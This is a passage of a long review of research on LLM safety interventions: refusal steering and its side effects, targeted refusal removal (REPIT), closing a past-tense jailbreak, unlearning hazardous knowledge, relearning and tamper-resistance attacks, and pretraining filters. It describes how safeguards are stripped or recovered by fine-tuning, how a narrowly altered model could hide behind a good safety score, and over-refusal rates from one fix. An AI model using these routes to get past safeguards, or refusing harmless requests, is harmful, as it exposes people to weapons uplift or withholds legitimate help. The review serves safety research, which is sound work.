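Removing the directions for one kind of refusal therefore affected the others almost as much. Removing fewer directions was more selective but had a weaker effect. At one layer of Gemma, removing one direction per category had an effect of 2.1 on the chosen category and 1.2 on the others. Removing two had effects of 4.3 and 3.8, and removing three had effects of 4.2 and 5.1.

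It is not very surprising that five kinds of refusal share internal mechanisms, and a choice between two words is a crude measure of what a model would write. But in a much broader study, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found side effects well beyond refusal. They scored three models on 67 behaviours, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, while steering one behaviour at a time. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and unsteered behaviours they tested showed a reliable side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for every behaviour steered.

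Most of these changes in other behaviours were small, with a median of 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering made answers either more elaborate or more terse. Steering a model to show more initiative will therefore probably make its answers longer too.

### Overlap and closeness to the decision

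Sharma and colleagues looked for properties of the subspaces that would explain the side effects. One is overlap, the average of cos²θ over the angles between two subspaces. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. The floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet (cos² 0° = 1) and are otherwise perpendicular (cos² 90° = 0), so their overlap is 0.5.

All five categories concern refusal, which by itself makes their subspaces look alike. The researchers therefore removed the directions most closely tied to the choice between refusing and complying before measuring overlap. This lowered the average overlap in Llama-3-8B from 0.83 to 0.67, still far above the 0.0005 for random subspaces.

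The overlap between two categories' subspaces is symmetric, but the side effects of removing them often weren't. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected decisions about harmful and sexually explicit requests, but removing the subspace for either of those affected decisions about deceptive requests much less. To explain this, Sharma and colleagues measured the angle between each category's subspace and the refuse-or-comply directions. In the smaller models, the biggest side effects mostly came from removing subspaces that lay close to those directions and overlapped with the affected category's subspace.

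These two quantities explain some of the pattern, but not enough to certify that a fix will leave other behaviours unchanged. The correlation between overlap and the size of a side effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, so even in Llama overlap accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. In several of the larger models described in the paper's appendix, categories further from the decision had larger effects, the reverse of the main finding.

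Ong and colleagues found an even stronger asymmetry. Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one reliably affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between two directions could predict this, because its value is the same whichever behaviour is steered. The best such measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict how much steering along it would weaken refusals, although some earlier studies had found that it did predict this.

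### Protecting chosen behaviours

A developer who knows in advance which behaviour to protect may still be able to remove side effects on it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models towards or away from accepting correction, seeking power and describing themselves as self-aware. Steering made jailbreaks more successful, even though none of these behaviours is about answering harmful requests.

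The researchers then looked for a direction that, when subtracted from the steering vector itself, would restore refusals of harmful requests while preserving the intended effect and adding no refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No steering | Ordinary steering | Refusal direction subtracted | Learned direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
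| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model. They also held up against three kinds of attack that were not used in the search. This partly addresses Goyal and Daumé's worry that a correction tuned on known jailbreaks would fail against new ones. Their task was probably harder, though, because steering a model to refuse less works directly against the behaviour they wanted to preserve.

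The method protected only the behaviours that the researchers set as requirements. In one test on Llama, they dropped the requirements to preserve the intended effect and to keep answering harmless requests. The attacks then almost never succeeded, but the model refused harmless requests 50 percentage points more often and moved away from the behaviour they were steering towards.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, left the steering vector uncorrected and replaced the MLP in one layer with a substitute trained to keep refusals steady under steering. In Gemma-3-12B, steering towards accepting correction had raised compliance with harmful requests from 10.9% to 35.0%, and the substitute brought this down to 12.9%. They trained it on harmful requests from one collection and tested it on three others, so the protection carried over to new requests. The experiments don't show what happened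 to behaviours the substitute wasn't trained to protect.

### Opening a single topic

The most precise result comes from removing a safeguard. *REPIT* (Siu, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone could switch off a model's refusals about one dangerous subject while it kept refusing everything else. The study used questions about weapons of mass destruction and five open-weight models with about 4 to 24 billion parameters.

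Ordinary steering weakened refusals on many subjects. With a method called RepIt, which targets one chosen subject, the models answered roughly 40–70% of the questions on that subject but only about 10% of harmful requests on others. This mostly held on four further safety tests, although refusals also weakened somewhat on related subjects. The correction that narrowed the steering direction was concentrated in 100 to 200 neurons.

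Refusals on different subjects share a great deal, as Sharma and colleagues found, but not everything. An honest developer could use the differences to let a model answer a toxicology laboratory's questions about poisons without also making it willing to write malware.

The same precision could hide a dangerous change from anyone who relies on a general safety score. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful requests, ten of them about one type of weapon. A model altered to answer all ten would score at most one percentage point worse than the original. Someone could publish such a model with a good safety score and tell only a few people what it will answer. Siu and colleagues also found that an existing test with questions about such weapons underestimated how much harmful help the altered models would give. A regulator would need a separate score for each dangerous subject, based on enough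 questions to detect a failure.

### Closing a single loophole

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, used precise changes for defence. Some models refuse to explain how to make a weapon but will explain how people made it in the past. The researchers set out to close this loophole and leave everything else alone, in three steps:

1. **Locate it.** They compared requests for which the past-tense trick worked with requests for which it failed, looking for attention heads involved only in the successes. (Heads are the units that work side by side in the attention part of a layer.)
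2. **Turn it down.** They learned a set of multipliers for those heads' outputs that made the model refuse.
3. **Retrain around it.** They fine-tuned the model on refusals with the multipliers in place, then took the multipliers away. The finished model therefore has new weights and needs no steering.

| Model | Past-tense attack succeeds | Refuses harmless requests that look harmful | Score on MMLU |
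|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% | 68.2 → 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% | 74.2 → 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% | 72.2 → 72.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% | 60.5 → 60.6 |

The fix worked and general knowledge survived, but the refusals of harmless requests in the middle column are a serious problem. Park and colleagues call their method surgical and say it minimises over-refusal, which is fair only in comparison with some cruder methods. Fine-tuning Qwen on a mixture with 30% past-tense refusals stopped the attack completely, but the model then refused 98.5% of these harmless requests. The test deliberately uses requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, so most users would see needless refusals far less often than in this test.

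The repaired Llama also resisted two other jailbreaks better. The success rate of one fell from 15% to 1%, and that of the other fell from 30% to 15%. Park and colleagues see this as a sign that the fix generalises, though some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

### What to measure before trusting a steering fix

A developer should first compare the chosen direction with a simple control, such as random directions of the same size, as with the repairs that Lee and colleagues tested. The developer should also check that the effect holds when prompts are written differently, because *SteerCheck* (2026) cites several studies in which it did not.

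Developers need to test a fix for over-refusal on jailbreaks, including some they did not use for tuning, and a fix for jailbreaks on harmless requests that look dangerous. They should report both sets of results by subject. *SteeringSafety* (2025) offers ready-made tests for nine aspects of safety, including bias and false statements, which would catch some effects that refusal tests miss.

Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 answers per model, each scored on all 67 behaviours, to check for every side effect. They also built a method that forecasts side effects from only 1,300 to 2,000 answers produced without steering. For the side effects it ranked as largest, it was right 68–78% of the time about whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. A developer could use such forecasts to decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace the tests.

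Developers who plan to use several fixes together also need to test them together. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that adding several steering vectors at different layers can compound the disturbance to a model and make its answers incoherent.

Later fine-tuning can give a steering fix new side effects. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour never produced a second, unrelated one at any layer or strength tested. After fine-tuning linked the two behaviours, the same kind of steering produced both. Each condition used only ten questions, but a company that fine-tunes a model after testing its steering would be wise to repeat the tests.

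## Unlearning dangerous knowledge after training

Refusal training, pruning and steering change what a model does but leave most of its knowledge in the weights. Developers use unlearning to try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more contagious. If this works, a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals can't extract that knowledge.

Researchers can make a model fail tests of dangerous knowledge while it keeps most of its other abilities. But a little fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back, which suggests the model never lost it.

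### An exam in hazardous knowledge

To test unlearning, researchers need to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, computer security and chemistry. An early version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to write.

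The questions cover material close to the real hazard, such as research that someone would need to understand before designing a new virus. Experts removed anything too sensitive to publish, including 122 biology questions that the team kept as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the private ones.

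A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is harder to interpret because a model that knows the individual facts may still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

The WMDP exam is still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper from November, uses it to measure hazardous knowledge and compares its own method with RMU, the unlearning method developed in the WMDP project.

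### How RMU works

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations when it reads about a dangerous subject. It requires a "forget" set of texts, such as biology papers related to the exam, and a "retain" set of harmless ones, such as Wikipedia articles. Training reduces the sum of two losses:

- **Forget loss.** This is the average of ‖h − cu‖² over the tokens of the forget texts. Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer, u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push.
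- **Retain loss.** This is the average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain texts, where h₀ is what the original model computes for the same text. The developer multiplies this loss by a number α, which sets how much weight to give to preserving other knowledge.

Suppose the activations for a hazardous sentence are (2, 1) and cu is (6, −2). The forget loss is (2 − 6)² + (1 + 2)² = 25, and training lowers it by moving the activations towards (6, −2). Training moves the activations for every other hazardous sentence towards the same point, so later layers receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the sentence was about. The retain loss starts at zero because the two models begin identical, and it grows if the activations for ordinary text change.

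In the early version of the paper, the method was called CUT, and its target was the difference between the activations for two prompts rather than a random direction. One prompt told the model that it was a novice in the subject, and the other told it that it was an expert. The scores below are for CUT. Guessing would get 25% in the first three columns of scores.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU (general knowledge) | MT-Bench (conversation) |
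|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 7.65 → 7.11 |

The averages don't show some of the damage to subjects close to the target. Zephyr still did well on college biology and computer science, but its scores fell sharply on computer security and introductory virology, where a medical student would notice the loss. The team didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

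RMU itself can do more damage than in the results above. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), applying RMU to Llama-3.1-8B lowered the biology score from 64.0% to 26.7%, but also lowered the MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%.

### Removed or only hidden?

Li and colleagues (2024) had two reasons to think the knowledge was gone. First, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answer from the unlearned model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. Second, they ran an automated search for text that would make Yi-34B answer a hazardous question. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. They ran the search on only one question from each of the two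 subjects.

A probe can miss knowledge that is still in a model's weights. If the model's activations turn to noise whenever a subject comes up, the probe can't detect what the model knows about it, even if the weights that store the facts haven't changed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes fail on RMU models but that people have extracted answers from those models with handwritten jailbreaks.

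Under a stricter proposed definition of removal, the weights left after unlearning a fact should not depend on what the fact was. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and a developer trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both worlds, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the true answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

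Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test that approximates it:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune it on four fifths of the facts.
4. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

The fine-tuning doesn't teach the model the remaining facts, so if the model gets them right much more often than it would by guessing, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along.

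The researchers tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training the model to give lower probability to the texts it should forget, and training it on wrong answers. They measured a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the remaining facts after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, this rate was at least 88% for every method. Even when they made RMU strong enough to cut accuracy on other knowledge to 25%, fine-tuning recovered most of the supposedly forgotten dates.

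Recently learned facts were easier to remove. Researchers fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, and the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Studies that test unlearning on newly taught fake facts may therefore make it look more effective than it is.

A method could pass this test without removing any knowledge, for example by hiding each fact in a different part of the network. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. But failing it is strong evidence that the knowledge is still there. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) also found that a smaller amount of fine-tuning could bring back unlearned knowledge.

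### Training a model to resist retraining

If fine-tuning can undo unlearning, a developer might train the model to resist it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, a method that trains a model to keep its safeguards under simulated fine-tuning attacks. They reported that the safeguards could withstand hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning, but their own tests found them vulnerable to methods that save compute by training only a few weights.

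In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested TAR and nine other defences in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and counted the steps a model needed to score 60% on WMDP biology. They stopped after about 510 steps.

| Defence | Score before relearning | Steps to 60%, slowest rate tested | Steps to 60%, fastest rate tested |
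|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached (55.8%) | 23 |
| RepNoise, which adds noise to harmful activations | 32.5% | Not reached (46.8%) | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached (30.7%) | 66 |

Each of the ten defences failed at one or more learning rates, and people routinely try several rates when fine-tuning. Someone who tested only the slowest rate would have concluded that TAR works very well.

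At the fastest rate, an attacker needed between six and seven times as many steps against the model protected by TAR as against the unprotected model. This adds little protection because, as Casper and colleagues noted, even thousands of steps may take only minutes. They suspect that methods like TAR fall short partly because their training covers too narrow a range of attacks. Defences that resist attack for longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

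### Why it is hard to slow training down

Rosati and colleagues also asked what would make a model slow to retrain. A defender could try to leave the model at a point where training gets stuck, but such points are rare and attackers can escape them. Moving the weights far from anything useful for the harmful task hasn't worked either, because a pretrained model is already close to being good at many tasks. The remaining factor is curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move.

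High curvature in the loss forces an attacker to take small steps. Suppose training has to bring two weights, x and y, to zero, and the loss is ½(Lx² + y²), where L is the curvature in the x direction. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηL and y by 1 − η. If L is 1, a learning rate of 1 brings both weights to zero in one step. If L is 10,000, any learning rate above 0.0002 makes x grow without limit, and even at 0.0002, halving y takes about 3,500 steps.

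The team's own defence, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by 3, SpecDef could make it multiply by 30,000 and add a second layer that multiplies by 0.0001, which gives the same result. But if a training step then raises the second number to 0.0002, the output doubles. In a real network, SpecDef enlarges the most influential directions in several grids of weights and adds layers to compensate.

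The researchers used SpecDef on a Llama model that had already unlearned hazardous biology. With a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning at each of the five learning rates wrecked the model's general language ability before the model relearned the hazardous biology. The defence changed scores on general tests by no more than about one percentage point. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

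SpecDef has two serious limits. It blocks all fine-tuning, so it would also stop a hospital from training the model on radiology reports. And an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, restoring normal training required about four times as many parameters when the multiplier was 100,000, and only ten times as many when the multiplier was raised a hundredfold to 10 million. The largest version needed just 9.3 gigabytes of graphics memory.

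Rosati and colleagues proved that a broad class of defences that work by slowing training share this weakness. Under their assumptions, a defender can raise curvature without limit only by changing the grids of weights, and an attacker can always reverse that change with an amount of computation proportional to the size of the model. They think these defences are useful against accidents and attackers with little skill or money, but not against a government that wants a weapon.

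### Removing every trace may not be enough

Even if unlearning removed all information about a dangerous subject from a model, an attacker wouldn't necessarily have to teach it the subject from the beginning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed this in October in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

Their simplest counterexample has one weight. The input X is either −1 or +1, the right answer is X, and the model outputs aX. If a is 0, the model contains no information about the answer and always outputs 0. But the loss, ½(a − 1)², has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one training step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

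Now suppose the model outputs abX, with two weights, a and b. It always outputs 0 if (a, b) is (0, 1) or (0, 0), so a knowledge test would find no difference between these two models. But one training step from (0, 1) reaches a perfect model, while ordinary training from (0, 0) never changes the weights because both slopes are zero.

The researchers saw something similar in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. Unlearning cut its accuracy on a two-way classification task from 91.7% to about 53%, close to guessing, and fine-tuning took 252 steps on average to restore it. In one run, they changed the weights without changing any of the model's outputs, and the recovery time fell from 280 steps to 25. This was a single run on a tiny model, but it means a slow recovery may partly reflect which of several equivalent sets of weights the developer happened to use.

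The proof also covers models that never saw the harmful data. It rules out only one kind of guarantee, but Rosati and colleagues stress that unlearning can still slow an attack in practice. To promise more than that, a developer would have to show that every attack an outsider could reasonably try is slow.

### Two newer attempts

Xiao and colleagues think unlearning is fragile because it changes the wrong directions in a model's activations. They measured how much the activations vary in each direction over the texts to be forgotten, and found that a few directions account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes these directions, and fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of the change.

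In their simplified theory, fine-tuning reverses about 1 − exp(−kσ²T) of a change along a direction with variance σ², where T is the number of training steps and k is a constant. An attack that reverses 95% of the change along a direction with a variance of 100 would reverse only about 3% along one with a variance of 1. Their method, published in May, therefore leaves out the high-variance directions when calculating the forget loss, so that more of the unlearning happens in the low-variance ones.

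They evaluated it with the test that Deeb and Roger designed. Adding the new method to RMU lowered the biology score after relearning only slightly, from 49.8% to 48.7%. The method did much better when combined with two other techniques, one of which also filters dominant directions out of each training update. With this combination, the biology score after relearning was 26.4%, compared with 29.7% without the new method, and MMLU fell by less than one point. On computer security, the new method lowered the score after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%.

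The results are impressive, and most of the improvement over RMU came from the older techniques. The researchers didn't test jailbreaks or quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision and can revive unlearned knowledge. The method appeared after the February tests, so an outside team still needs to attack it at many learning rates.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attempt to block the learning signal. Many models pass values through a function called SiLU, whose slope is 0.5 at zero but only about −0.0004 at −10. Training adjusts weights in proportion to such slopes, so it can barely change a weight whose signal passes through a strongly negative value. The method first trains a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden material to see which values rise. It then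 pushes those values down in the original model, while suppressing harmful answers and preserving ordinary ones.

The improvement over older methods was small. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on new hazardous texts, Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on WMDP biology with the new method, 34.8% with RMU and 65.4% with no defence. All of these attacks used the same fairly low learning rate. That could explain much of why RMU looked strong in this test but weak in February's, although the two tests also used different models and training data.

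The researchers also tested whether the method could stop a model from learning facts about invented authors that it had never seen. It helped in several smaller models, but in the largest, Qwen3.5-9B, it made no useful difference when the attacker's facts differed from those the defender had used. The "seal" is also partial. In a two-billion-parameter model, it reduced the relevant slopes by only about 24%. One advantage over SpecDef is that three sealed models could still learn economics about as well as unprotected ones.

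### Where unlearning can still help

Most of these failures require someone to train the model, which people who can only send prompts to a closed model can't do. For closed models, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a sensible arrangement in which the provider gives the public an unlearned model and gives approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the full one. If the provider also sells fine-tuning, it can repeat the unlearning on each customer's version before deploying it.

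This would make unlearning a useful second barrier behind refusals. A jailbreak written to overcome a refusal may produce only gibberish if the model can't retrieve the answer. But handwritten jailbreaks have worked against RMU, and another unlearning method failed when researchers changed only the format of the questions.

A model can also help with a subject it doesn't know if someone supplies the relevant papers or lets it search the web. According to Casper and colleagues, some unlearning methods stop a model from using such documents, but fine-tuning removes that protection too. A provider can at least monitor what users upload and what the model retrieves.

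## Keeping dangerous knowledge separate during pretraining

Unlearned knowledge comes back easily because the model acquired it in pretraining and most of it is still in the weights. A developer can try to prevent this at the pretraining stage. One approach is to leave texts about a dangerous subject out of the training data. Another is to train on those texts but store what the model learns from them in a reserved part of the network, which the developer can delete afterwards.

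If either approach works, an attacker has to train the model on the subject instead of restoring knowledge it already contains. But the developer must usually choose the subject before an expensive training run begins.

### Leaving out whole documents

Developers already filter pretraining data for other reasons. *Beam*, a language model from November, is typical. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its developers removed duplicates, personal data and material unsuitable for the workplace, but postponed detection tailored to individual harms.

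O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a filter aimed at knowledge related to biological weapons. It has two stages:

1. **Keyword search.** A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and software searched the training data for them. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set.
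2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checked the rest and picked out those to remove.

The classifier needed less than 1% of the compute used to train the main model, because most documents never reached it.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in the final part. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models still resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand.

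This is a far better result than unlearning has achieved, but even the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge. The team stopped training it once it scored 50% on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. A stronger model might learn more from whatever the filter missed.

### Leaving out single words

Many documents mix dangerous and harmless material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured this in a collection of educational web pages, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. A classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of their tokens were about medicine. About 77% of all the documents contained at least one medical token. A filter that removes whole documents therefore discards a lot of useful text and still lets some medical text through.

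They instead filtered individual tokens, using either masking or removal. Masking leaves a medical token in place as context but drops it from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal drops the token from the loss too, and replaces it with a blank placeholder. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and checked that the models still learned biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

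They measured the effect by how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one 7,000th of the filtered model's training compute after token removal, and about one 30th after document filtering. The difference between the two methods was smaller in multiple-choice tests, because both left the models close to guessing on two medical exams. In longer answers, the token-filtered models were clearly worse, and one blamed botulism, a form of food poisoning, on bullying, peer pressure and social media.

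Rathi and Radford tested whether a model without knowledge of a subject can still recognise questions it should refuse. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no noticeable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

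The researchers suggest that a model only needs to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text to refuse a whole subject. Small token-filtered models struggled with finer distinctions, such as telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train such a model to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective. Labeling errors also made it less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, and large models can learn most other subjects from what remains, but performance falls somewhat on all subjects.

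### Storing a subject in its own weights

A filter that catches nearly all hazardous documents also discards many harmless ones, and any hazardous documents it misses stay in the training data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Their alternative, selective gradient masking, is meant to work even when some hazardous documents are unlabelled.

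They tried it on English Wikipedia with a model of 254 million parameters, treating biology as the dangerous subject. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. The label on each text determined which weights it could change:

| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
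| Labelled as another subject | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The model can work without them because it has been trained on other subjects with those weights switched off.

Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology text tends to change them more than the general weights, although what the model learns from it could in principle be stored anywhere in the network. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller experiment by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens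 of it, or 0.7% as much. If a filter had missed the same text, the model could have learned from all of it.

The Wikipedia comparison used two filters, one that removed only biology articles and another that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each altered model, so a high number means a large loss of knowledge.

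| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Some figures are negative because the filtered models were trained on more general text in the time saved. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, but did much more damage to related subjects than the narrower filter. Whether the extra removal justifies that damage depends on how dangerous the last few per cent of biology would be.

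All three methods were far more durable than RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations. Restoring ordinary performance on biology took fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text after RMU, 85 million after the narrower filter, and 92 million after either the broader filter or masking.

A developer might want to keep the reserved weights for a biology laboratory instead of deleting them. But the standard form of the method produces a model that is weak in biology even with those weights in place. An ordinary model could match its biology performance with 85% less compute, because the method lets so few weights learn from labelled biology articles. Looser versions of the masking performed much better with the reserved weights in place, and deleting those weights still removed most of the knowledge.

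### One training run, sixteen models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method meant to make the reserved knowledge useful as well as removable. The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds neurons to the MLP in every layer and divides them into modules, one for each dangerous subject. A provider can then keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else.

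If h is the input to a layer's MLP, the output is E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …. E₁ is the general MLP, each other E is a module, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Deleting a module removes its term from the sum.

The main experiment used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised software. Each module had a tenth as many neurons per layer as the general MLP. Training followed these rules:

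- **Text on a dangerous subject.** The general weights and the matching module make the prediction together. The module learns from every batch of such text, while the general weights learn from only about half of the batches.
- **General text.** The general weights always learn from it. In about a fifth of the batches, a randomly chosen module is active and learns too, so that the general weights work well with or without it.

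Letting the general weights learn from some of the dangerous text makes the complete model better at the dangerous subject, but it also means that more knowledge of the subject remains after the provider deletes the module.

### How much ability is left

Roland and colleagues compare an altered model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. They find the point in the ordinary model's training at which its loss on a subject matched the altered model's final loss, and report the share of training completed by that point as a compute ratio.

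Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology is 3.0 halfway through training and 2.8 at the end. An altered model with a loss of 3.0 has a compute ratio of 0.5, because the ordinary model reached that loss halfway through training. A loss of 2.8 gives a ratio of 1. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for every subject the developer keeps and 0 for every deleted subject.

In practice, a model's score on a deleted subject doesn't fall to 0, because other text teaches the model a good deal about how any text continues. In a test on children's stories, a model using GRAM still scored 0.61 on one deleted topic. A model that had never seen stories on that topic scored 0.65, so GRAM had removed about as much as filtering could.

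In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each dangerous subject. Deleting a subject's module removed nearly as much ability in that subject as filtering it out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model. The researchers then fine-tuned the altered models on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. The GRAM model resisted relearning it about as well as the filtered model did, while a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, regained almost all of its ability. This attack was small, and Roland and colleagues expect that one with much more data would partly restore the ability even in a filtered model.

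Each of the four modules can be on or off, so a single training run gives 16 possible models. Filtering would need 16 separate runs to produce them. The main comparison covered five of the 16, and in a further test, switching on all four modules did not make the model worse at virology.

A simpler way to get several models from one filtered model is to train a LoRA add-on for each subject. This matched GRAM when only one add-on was active, but combining all four lowered performance in every category.

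GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, so the general weights learned from half of the dangerous material. GRAM kept every module active for unlabelled text, which let the relevant module absorb much of the dangerous material in it. After that module was deleted, GRAM had a much lower compute ratio on the dangerous subjects than either alternative. But the labels were missing at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those that use unusual terms. It is still unclear how well GRAM would work in that case.

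### Bigger models and smaller ratios

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio for deleted virology fell as the models grew. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on virology, larger models recovered less of it relative to ordinary models of the same size.

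That is encouraging, but the larger models were still better at virology in absolute terms. Suppose a small model has a ratio of 0.4 and a large one has a ratio of 0.2, but training the large model took 1,000 times as much compute. The large model is as good at virology as an ordinary model of the same size trained with 200 times the small model's total compute. An attacker cares about what the model can do, so a falling ratio doesn't mean the danger is falling.

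GRAM is also far from everyday use. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary by Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says that no Claude model uses the method and that none may ever use it. The experiments measured only how well models predict text, and Roland and colleagues list teaching a GRAM model to follow instructions as an open problem. Chatbots need that training, which could spread knowledge between the modules and the general weights.

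### Training against the subject

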